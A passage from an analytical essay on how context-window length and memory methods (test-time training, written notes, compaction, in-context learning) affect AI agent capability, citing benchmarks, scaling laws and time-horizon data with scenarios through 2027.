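
The gradient shows how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. Only part of the last quarter of the network changes, which protects what the model learned earlier. The developers train the starting weights so that these adjustments will be useful, which makes training 3.4 times as slow on short texts.

Each new token takes the same time however much text came before it. NVIDIA's *Reimagining LLM Memory* reports that a 3-billion-parameter model ran 2.7 times as fast as one with full attention at 128,000 tokens, and 35 times as fast at two million. It also predicted text slightly better than the full-attention model at every length tested, though most of the advantage came from early in the text and the two models were almost equal near the end. Those tests stopped at 128,000 tokens, so they don't show how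 well the model predicts text at two million.

The method is very poor at exact recall. Tandon and colleagues hid a passkey in a long text and asked for it back:

| Text length (tokens) | Share of the text inside the 8,000-token window | Test-time training | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16,000 | 50% | 46% | 100% |
| 32,000 | 25% | 24% | 100% |
| 64,000 | 13% | 13% | 100% |
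| 128,000 | 6% | 6% | 99% |

The success rate closely follows the share of the text still in the sliding window. The model apparently recalled the key only when the key was still in that window, and its updated weights kept almost nothing of that detail. NVIDIA compares test-time training to a brain and retrieval to a notepad, and expects agents to need both. The comparison is fair for exact details, but better prediction of the next word in a book is only indirect evidence that a model can learn a job through test-time training.

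*The Memory Problem*, an essay on long-context research, points out that such a model is also harder to serve to many users at once, because its weights change with every context. In a version with 760 million parameters, each user would need a separate copy of 88 million of them. Unlike a KV cache, though, that copy stays the same size however long the text gets.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

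ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, provides the most striking result for memory outside the window. Players must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with one harness (the software around the model) and 99.9% with another.

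In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. It cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000, because Astra didn't have to work out the same things again. With low reasoning effort, Astra scored 17.5% in the Standard harness and 98.0% in the Provider Adapter harness.

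Both harnesses give Astra a memory, and they differ in two features, so the 37-point difference doesn't measure what memory adds. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games with the same two changes, but it doesn't give a separate score for each. OpenAI also trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so the Standard harness may lower their scores partly because it differs from their training.

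The model matters at least as much. With both settings on, Sol still scored far below Astra, though on a different set of games. Other software can apparently produce a similar jump. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, which scores about 30% in the official harness. That is a vendor's result for its own product, and a harness can help a model in ways other than giving it memory.

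The games also suit written notes unusually well because their rules are fixed and a player can describe the current state in one line, which isn't possible in most jobs. One of Astra's notes reads "P=(24,20), empty, facing west".

### Can a model learn to write better notes?

Patel's saxophone argument applies to every method here that relies on written descriptions, because a summary won't preserve a skill that people can't put into words. *When Memories Get Good* counters that models write poor notes because the task is very hard for them, and that their notes should improve as models get more intelligent, especially if developers train them for it. A good note contains what a fresh copy of the model doesn't know and will need, in as few words as possible, so the model writing it has to predict how that copy will interpret it.

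The essay proposes training this with RL. A model finishes a task and writes short notes plus longer documentation. A fresh copy then gets both and attempts another task, which is usually similar, sometimes unrelated and occasionally identical. The reward is the combined score on all the tasks, minus a small penalty for the length of the notes. The unrelated tasks are meant to teach the model to ignore notes that don't apply. The author had not tested the idea.

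Developers already do something close to it within a single task. *Training Composer for longer horizons*, by Cassano and Rush, describes how Cursor, a maker of programming software, trains its Composer model to summarize its own work during RL. According to daily.dev's summary of the post, this produces half as much compaction error as a carefully written prompt and uses a fifth as many tokens. In one case, Composer worked through 170 turns and several times reduced more than 100,000 tokens to about 1,000. *CompactionRL* (2026) likewise trains the model on both the summaries it writes and its actions.

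This is good evidence that training improves summaries of programming work. It doesn't yet answer Patel, because a programmer's progress is mostly saved on disk and a test can check the result. In his example, the model learned his taste from paragraphs he had rewritten. Software could save those paragraphs and reload them for the next essay. That may work better than describing his style, because a few thousand tokens of examples might preserve what a description would lose. It works only if the model can learn the skill from examples in its context. Skills that take thousands of attempts to acquire would probably have to be trained into the weights.

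### Which tasks need everything in view

When an agent can tell where to look, it needs only selected parts of the stored material. This is true of answering a question about a codebase, finding a clause in a contract, and most work that leaves its results in files. A large store and a window of ordinary size should be enough for these tasks. Standing rules are an exception, because an agent won't search for a rule it has forgotten. They are usually short, so software can keep them in the window at all times.

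Some tasks depend on every line but don't require a model to read all the lines at once. To count complaints by type, for example, a model can label each complaint separately and a program can add up the labels. Tasks that compare pairs of items are also manageable when the items' labels are enough to make the comparison. But if a model has to judge every pair itself, as when looking for subtle contradictions among 1,000 witness statements, it has to make 499,500 judgments. A model that reads all the statements together might notice a contradiction without checking every pair, though it might also miss one.

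A long window has the clearest advantage when a detail's importance depends on something that comes much later. An editor judging whether a novel's ending is convincing can't rely on summaries of the early chapters, because whoever wrote the summaries didn't know which small events the ending would depend on. Legal disputes and long investigations are often similar. An agent can go back to the original text, but it first has to suspect that something relevant is there.

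Much office work needs only a small part of what happened over the past three years, so an agent might do it without holding Nesov's 44 million tokens in one window. It is less certain that the agent would choose the right part. In Chen and colleagues' web research tasks, where the agent had a summary but no stored history to search, about two-thirds of the runs failed after a late compaction.

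## What longer memory adds to capability

In most published measurements, more context helps a model, but each doubling helps less than the one before. When researchers gave the same agent a window five times as long and changed nothing else, its score rose by about five points. The tasks that leading models can complete have become several times longer in periods when their windows didn't grow. The case for much longer windows therefore depends mainly on uses that are hard to test today, such as learning a job from months of records or training on tasks that take weeks.

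### Predicting the next token

Researchers have measured the returns to length most precisely on next-token prediction. The loss measures how little probability a model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. Xiong, Liu and Molybog (2023), in *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models*, extended Llama 2 to windows of up to 32,768 tokens and found that its loss *L* depends on context length *c* as follows:

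*L*(*c*) = (α/*c*)^β + γ

Loss falls as a power law in context length toward a floor, γ, which no amount of context can lower. Each doubling of the context removes the same fraction of the loss above γ. The power law's three constants, including γ, differ between model sizes.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, estimated that avoidable loss falls as a power of context length, with exponents of 0.325 for simple stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia articles. At those values, doubling the context removes only 17–20% of the avoidable loss, and ten times as much context removes about half. The estimates come from the early part of the curve, so they are weak evidence of what a second million tokens would add.

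Their theory also explains why a model may be unable to use distant text. The statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance, and a model can learn it only if it stands out from chance patterns in the training data. The strength of those chance patterns is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data. If the link's strength halves each time the distance doubles, a model needs four times as much training data to use text twice as far away.

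This suggests that there is a best context length for training on a given amount of data. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports such a length for small models trained on 200 million to 750 million tokens of web text. Beyond it, even relevant context raised the loss. The best length increased with the amount of data.

#### When longer training windows hurt

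Training on longer windows can make a model worse. In *Information Abundance Paradox* (August 2026), Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi trained models of four sizes, from 20 million to 750 million parameters, on 10 billion tokens from long books, varying only the length of the training window. Scores on language understanding and factual questions peaked at around 2,048 tokens, and text prediction was best at around 8,192. Beyond those lengths, results got worse at all four model sizes.

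Their explanation is that a model has less need to store a fact in its weights if the fact is usually in its context. They tested this by continuing to train larger models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on questions that came with eight documents. Models trained with relevant documents did better when the test provided helpful documents, but worse when it provided none or misleading ones.

The 2,048 and 8,192 figures probably don't apply to leading models, which train on over a thousand times as much text. Developers also train mostly on shorter texts and switch to longer ones near the end, as Meta did with Llama 3. The pretraining experiment tested the models on short inputs, so it measured what they had stored in their weights and not how well they could use a long document.

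But the trade-off may still exist at larger scales. Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that long-context versions of two published model families, Phi-3 and OLMo 3, do worse on standard tests than the short-context versions, despite more training. Amodei's argument relies on broad knowledge in the weights as well as learning from context, and training for longer contexts could weaken that knowledge.

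*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for the late training stage. As developers add training text in this stage, errors on long inputs fall as a power law toward a floor. The test of this law included a model more than three times as large as any used to fit it. More training on long texts may therefore keep improving a model's use of them, even if it doesn't improve performance on short questions.

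### Learning from examples in the context

In-context learning is closer to what an employee does, because the model sees worked examples and then handles a new case. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, gave a small Llama 2 model up to about 2,000 examples of sorting tasks, such as matching a bank customer's message to one of 77 kinds of request. Accuracy rose by an average of 36.8 points from 10 examples to 1,000, or about 18 points per tenfold increase. The returns were roughly logarithmic over this range, and on several tasks accuracy was still rising at the end.

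Bertsch and colleagues tested two much stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, on only one task, and both stopped improving early. Some of their gain came just from learning which labels they were allowed to use.

The team also tested why many examples help. They prevented the examples from attending to one another over long distances but let the final question attend to all of them, and accuracy hardly changed. The model was apparently looking up similar examples rather than combining thousands into a more general skill. Amodei's comparison with on-the-job learning requires more than this kind of lookup. On most tasks, training the weights on many more examples than fit in the window gave the best results.

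In several later experiments, the gains from adding examples leveled off, often well before the context window was full. In *MatheMagic* (2025), which tests arithmetic with altered rules, GPT-5 stopped improving after about 32 examples, although the test went up to 512. In *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026), models translating into languages with little training data gained little after 16,000 to 66,000 tokens of examples, with up to a million available. *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (2026) suggests that once the examples have shown the model what the task is, further ones are mostly redundant.

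But models can stop improving while there is still more to learn from the examples. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026) gave several language models and TabPFN-3 Plus, a model built for tables, the same labeled rows of data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, TabPFN-3 Plus's score rose from 0.696 with four examples to 0.845 with 64. GPT-4o-mini's score rose by 0.038 from the first four examples and by 0.018 from the last 56. The language models in this test were small or old, so newer flagship models may do better.

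A job can need a long context even if a model stops improving on any one task after relatively few examples. Suppose a job consists of 1,000 small skills, and a model can learn each from 32 examples of 1,000 tokens. Each skill needs 32,000 tokens, so the whole job needs 32 million. The model would also have to recognize which examples apply to the case in front of it. A test that repeats one kind of exercise doesn't measure how much the model gains from having examples of every skill, or how hard it is to find the relevant ones.

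Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, offer a formula for how context and training work together. For inputs that fit in the window, a model's score is the product of two terms, one for training compute and one for context, and both saturate:

score = [1 − exp(−*A*(*C*/*C*₀)^α)] × [1 − exp(−*B*(*n*/*n*₀)^β)]

*C* is training compute, *n* is the length of the input, and the other values depend on the task. The formula fits variants of Llama 2 on three tasks with average errors of about 1 to 4 points.

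Because the terms multiply, added context helps a better-trained model more. Suppose more context raises the second term from 0.5 to 0.8. A model whose training term is 0.4 goes from 20% to 32%, while one at 0.9 goes from 45% to 72%. Measurements on weak models may therefore understate what a strong model would gain, unless the strong model already does the task well without examples.

### What a longer window does for agents

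The most direct evidence comes from *EdgeBench* (2026), which tests how well agents learn from realistic environments over many hours. It ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 42 tasks, once with a 200,000-token window and once with a million-token window. In both setups, the model could also save files and notes and compact its history. It scored 5.8 points higher with the longer window after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve.

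The agent had other kinds of memory in both versions, so these points measure what a longer window adds to them. The gain is real but small for five times the context. With only two window sizes, we can't tell whether further increases would bring the same gain or a smaller one. If the returns were logarithmic, a further tenfold increase would add six to eight points.

The lead didn't grow over the twelve hours, even though an agent has more history to remember as it works. The notes and files may have captured most of what the later work needed, so that the longer window helped mainly with material the agent was using at the time.

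Experiments that shrink the context show a similar pattern. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) shows that agents succeed less often with a smaller context, even if they can look up the lost information, and that the drop is much larger on longer tasks. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) finds that, with less context, the chance of succeeding in all three attempts falls faster than the chance of succeeding at least once. The agent can often still do the task, but less reliably, which may matter more to a business than the average score.

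#### Working through more tokens than the window holds

An agent can also work through more tokens over a task than it can see at once. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models use 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt on five tests. Software compacted the context whenever it passed 130,000 tokens. The paper also draws on cybersecurity tests with a similar setup and budgets of up to 100 million tokens.

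| Test | Increase in tokens per attempt | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points |

The benefit of a larger token budget depends heavily on the task. Performance on medical advice levelled off early, while all ten models tested on a set of hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. Newer models generally made better use of large budgets. An agent with a context window of ordinary size can therefore work on very long tasks, at least when the task's environment preserves its progress.

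Some of these gains came from extra attempts, since a model could submit up to 999 answers and, in half the runs on the five main tests, got feedback on whether each was right. But splitting the same number of tokens across several fresh starts helped less on tasks with a working environment than on plain questions, so what an agent builds up during a single attempt seems to matter for those tasks.

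### Time horizons on an unchanged window

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks a model can handle. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and has the model attempt the same ones. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. The first four horizons below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives the figure for Opus 4.6, and METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May.

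| Model | Release | Window (tokens) | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 8,000 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 200,000 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 272,000 (input) | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 200,000 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 1,000,000 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Apr 2026 | 1,000,000 | at least 16 hours |

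From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the context window grew about 125-fold and the horizon about 200-fold. Based on these two models alone, horizons might appear to rise in proportion to context, or slightly faster.

The steps in between don't fit that conclusion. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the horizon grew more than fivefold in nine months while the window stayed at 200,000 tokens. Opus 4.5 also had a longer horizon than GPT-5 despite its shorter window, and Google had offered ten times as much context as Opus 4.5 18 months earlier. When Anthropic lengthened the window fivefold for Opus 4.6, the horizon slightly more than doubled. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%, but an error of that size wouldn't change this pattern.

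So horizons can grow quickly without longer windows. Context may still matter, because any of three other changes could have made up for a fixed window. Over the same period, models became able to use much more of the windows they had and received more RL on long tasks, and the software around them got better at preserving notes. *EdgeBench* is better evidence about the window itself because it kept the model the same.

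METR's tasks may also be too short for the window to matter much. At Nesov's rate of 40,000 tokens a day, a person reads or thinks through about 60,000 tokens in twelve hours of work, or a day and a half, which fits easily into a 200,000-token window. Agents often use far more tokens than this, but much of the extra is tool output or abandoned attempts that they don't need to keep.

#### Are long tasks a good test of usable context?

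On LessWrong, one commenter agreed that models could deeply process far fewer than 200,000 tokens but questioned the claim that this number had barely grown. The commenter considered success on long agent tasks the best available proxy for it, and argued that agents could not be improving so quickly at these tasks if poor use of context were holding them back.

Another participant replied that some long tasks are just lists of steps, each needing only the previous step's result. A model gets better at those by making fewer mistakes, without remembering more. A third thought METR's examples might favor agents with no long-term memory. For one task that takes a person an hour, a model might fit all the example files into its window and write the program from scratch. Fixing a bug in a large project might also take an hour, but only for an engineer who already knows the project.

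I expect success on a long task to show that a model can use as much context as that task needs, which may not be very much. A better proxy would compare tasks that take people equally long but require different amounts of background knowledge.

Noosphere89's point that people keep making progress on hard problems came from the pseudonymous essayist Gwern. Gwern added that people often fail at a step, repeat it and soon succeed almost every time, even when the earlier successes are millions of tokens' worth of experience in the past. Gwern doubted that attention over a context window could explain this.

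McFadyen and colleagues' results suggest that newer models also keep making progress for longer, since many were still gaining after millions of tokens. However, the curves show cumulative success, so they can't fall even if a model gets worse as it continues. They also don't show whether a model learns to repeat a difficult step reliably.

More memory may not close this gap. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared 517 people with five leading models on exploring small grid worlds and then solving problems that depended on the worlds' rules. The people did much better, which the paper attributes to how they explored and changed their beliefs. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that models have since improved a great deal at this, though Astra had memory of its earlier reasoning.

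### How much experience fits in a window

Epoch AI and Nesov give very different figures for how many tokens a period of work takes. To make them comparable, the table counts every day of the year and assumes eight hours of screen recording a day.

| What the record contains | Tokens per day | Time covered by 1 million tokens | Tokens per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and thinking (Nesov) | 40,000 | 25 days | 15 million |
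| Reading and thinking in words (Epoch AI) | about 100,000 | 10 days | about 35 million |
| Screen recording (Epoch AI) | 14.4 million | 33 minutes | 5.3 billion |

The two estimates for text, neither of which is based on measurements of people at work, differ mainly in how they count thinking. Epoch AI assumes that a person reads 30,000 tokens a day and thinks for six hours a day at the speed of speech, 125 words a minute, which adds 60,000 tokens. It rounds the total up to 100,000. Nesov's estimate of 40,000 tokens a day covers both reading and thinking. Three years therefore come to 44 million tokens by Nesov's count and more than 100 million by Epoch AI's.

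Screen recording uses so many more tokens because it saves two images a second, even when nothing has changed. If a person spends a minute reading one page, the recording takes 120 images, or 30,000 tokens, while the text of the page might take 700. Epoch AI's figure of ten billion tokens for eight months is based on recording day and night. At eight hours a day, the same number of tokens would last nearly two years.

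Software could avoid much of this by saving an image only when the screen changes. If the screen changed every 20 seconds on average, a year would take about 130 million tokens instead of 5.3 billion. But Epoch AI notes that an image full of text may need more than 250 tokens.

The right count depends on the job. A text record might be enough for someone who drafts contracts, but not for Patel's biologist, who has to learn what a macrophage looks like on her laboratory's slides.

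#### Fitting is not learning

Token counts also don't tell us whether the record is useful. Qiu (2026), in *Context Scaling*, gives the example of a million-token window full of static documentation, which may add little to a model's performance. He names four ways for relevant information to fail to help, and Patel's video editor could run into all of them:

- **Availability:** Patel explained what he wanted in a conversation that nobody recorded.
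- **Fidelity:** the record says that he rejected an edit but leaves out why.
- **Selection:** the software leaves the right conversation out of the window.
- **Utilization:** the conversation is in the window, and the model ignores it.

A longer window directly helps with selection because the software has to leave less out. It can also help with fidelity by reducing the need for summaries. It can't supply conversations that nobody recorded, and it could make utilization harder by adding text that resembles the relevant part. Qiu describes the existing scaling laws for context as restricted to particular settings, so we can't use them to predict how much skill a model would gain from months of recorded work.

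### Longer training runs and slower experiments

Longer context could also improve capability by allowing RL on longer tasks. Epoch AI cites OpenAI's Deep Research, which was trained partly in this way, as an example of RL helping a model stay consistent over long tasks. Some models lacked that consistency on Vending-Bench, where they run a small vending-machine business. They suddenly went off course and lost large sums well before their context windows were full.

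Such training takes a lot of compute when successes are rare. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts needs 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one success and about 300 for a 95% chance. At 10 million tokens each, 300 attempts at a single task take three billion tokens.

Some evidence suggests that training on long inputs also improves performance on agent tasks. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with 50 steps of long-context RL. The model's scores rose by 4.8 points on GAIA and 7.0 points on BrowseComp, two tests that require searching the web. The training questions weren't web-search tasks, so the improvement suggests a more general skill, though this is a preliminary result for one small model.

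Simply allowing more context during training may not be enough to make a model more capable. In *LexiHorizon* (2026), search agents that kept all their old tool output showed no sustained improvement in training. When software limited how much old output they saw, their rewards rose and they searched more deeply, probably because most of the old search results had only distracted them.

Removing context carelessly can be just as harmful. *T1* (2026) describes a training run in which 98.3% of full summaries failed because of mismatched settings, leaving the agents with only fragments of their history. The agents repeated finished work, and the average attempt grew from 22 turns to 30. Part of what they learned in training was how to cope with a memory fault that the developers could have fixed. A longer window would make such faults less common, but developers would still have to decide what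 belongs in it.

#### Why iteration slows down

The time each attempt takes may be a bigger obstacle than its cost. At 100 tokens a second, a model takes 2.8 hours to write an attempt of a million tokens and 28 hours to write one of 10 million. If training needs 1,000 updates, each after a complete round of attempts, it takes about four months with the shorter attempts and more than three years with the longer ones.

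Running more attempts in parallel gives the model more to learn from in each update, but it doesn't make the longest attempt finish sooner. Noam Brown made the same point about research in general, where a laboratory can run several experiments at once but often needs their results before it can choose the next ones.

Developers can partly avoid this problem by rewarding progress before a task is finished, updating the model while some attempts are still running, or training mainly on shorter tasks and hoping that the skills carry over. It also helps that much of a long context consists of files and tool output, which a model reads much faster than it writes. But none of this speeds up a program that takes a week to run.

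### Three cases to the end of 2027

The best-known published timeline models don't use context length as an input. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report of 2020 and Tom Davidson's takeoff model of 2023 rely mainly on computing power. Cotra's report does include a "horizon length", but this is the amount of experience needed during training to determine whether a change has improved the model, which is closer to slow feedback than to the size of a context window. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, uses METR's time horizons and projects that they will double every 4 to 4.5 months.

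A forecast based on horizons includes the effect context has had so far but doesn't separate it from other causes. The forecast will be too optimistic if context windows start to limit agents that they didn't limit before, and it could be too pessimistic if windows suddenly get much longer. The cases below start from a million tokens at the end of 2026 and show what one year of growth at each rate would provide.

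| Growth in 2027 | Window at the end of 2027 | Reading and thinking, Nesov's rate | Reading and thinking, Epoch AI's rate | Screen recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 million | 25 days | 10 days | 33 minutes |
| 10-fold | 10 million | 8 months | 3 months | 5.6 hours |
| 30-fold | 30 million | 2 years | 10 months | 17 hours |

#### The window stays at a million tokens

Agents could still improve a great deal, as they did in 2025. Better training could help them reason over a full million-token context instead of just finding passages in it, and better notes could help them carry more from one session to the next. These improvements should be enough for most work whose results are saved in files, including much of programming.

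But the window could become more of a limitation during the year. If horizons double every four months from 12 hours in February 2026, they will reach 80 hours in early 2027 and 200 hours by the middle of the year. A person takes in a million tokens in 80 hours of work at Epoch AI's rate, or in 200 hours at Nesov's. Agents would then depend on notes and summaries for the longest tasks, even if they used no more tokens than a person.

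An agent would still have trouble with work where nobody knows in advance which details will matter. Patel's video editor learns for six months, which takes 7 million tokens by Nesov's count and 18 million by Epoch AI's. With a million-token window, an agent would have to get most of that experience from selected records or new weights.

#### The window grows tenfold

A window of 10 million tokens would hold the editor's six months by Nesov's count, though not by Epoch AI's. It would also hold most of the documents and discussion from a months-long project, so an agent could check an old decision against the original conversation. Scores on tests like *EdgeBench* might rise by only a few more points, but the benefit could be larger for work that today's tests don't cover.

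With a cache as compact as DeepSeek-V4's, many companies could afford to store this much context. Developers would still have to pay for training at that length and show that models can reason over it. An agent would have room for less than a day of screen recording, so it would still need some other way to learn visual skills. Copies of an agent would not automatically share what each one learned in its context window.

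#### The window grows 30-fold

An agent with 30 million tokens of context could easily hold the editor's six months by either count, or about two years of an office worker's reading and thinking by Nesov's estimate. This would be the fairest test yet of whether in-context learning can replace experience, because a failure would be hard to blame on a lack of space.

A context window that holds two years of work would require rapid growth, after more than two years in which the largest windows on the market grew little. Better hardware couldn't deliver that growth within a year, so developers would need very small caches, a cheaper way to train on long texts, and customers willing to pay for the result. RL on tasks that fill the window would be slow, so models might end up much better at storing two years of work than at learning from it.

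Even if that training succeeded, the model might only apply what is already in the record. An editor with two years' experience sometimes develops a style that nobody has shown them. If TsviBT is right, this would still be difficult for a model with every conversation from those two years in its context.
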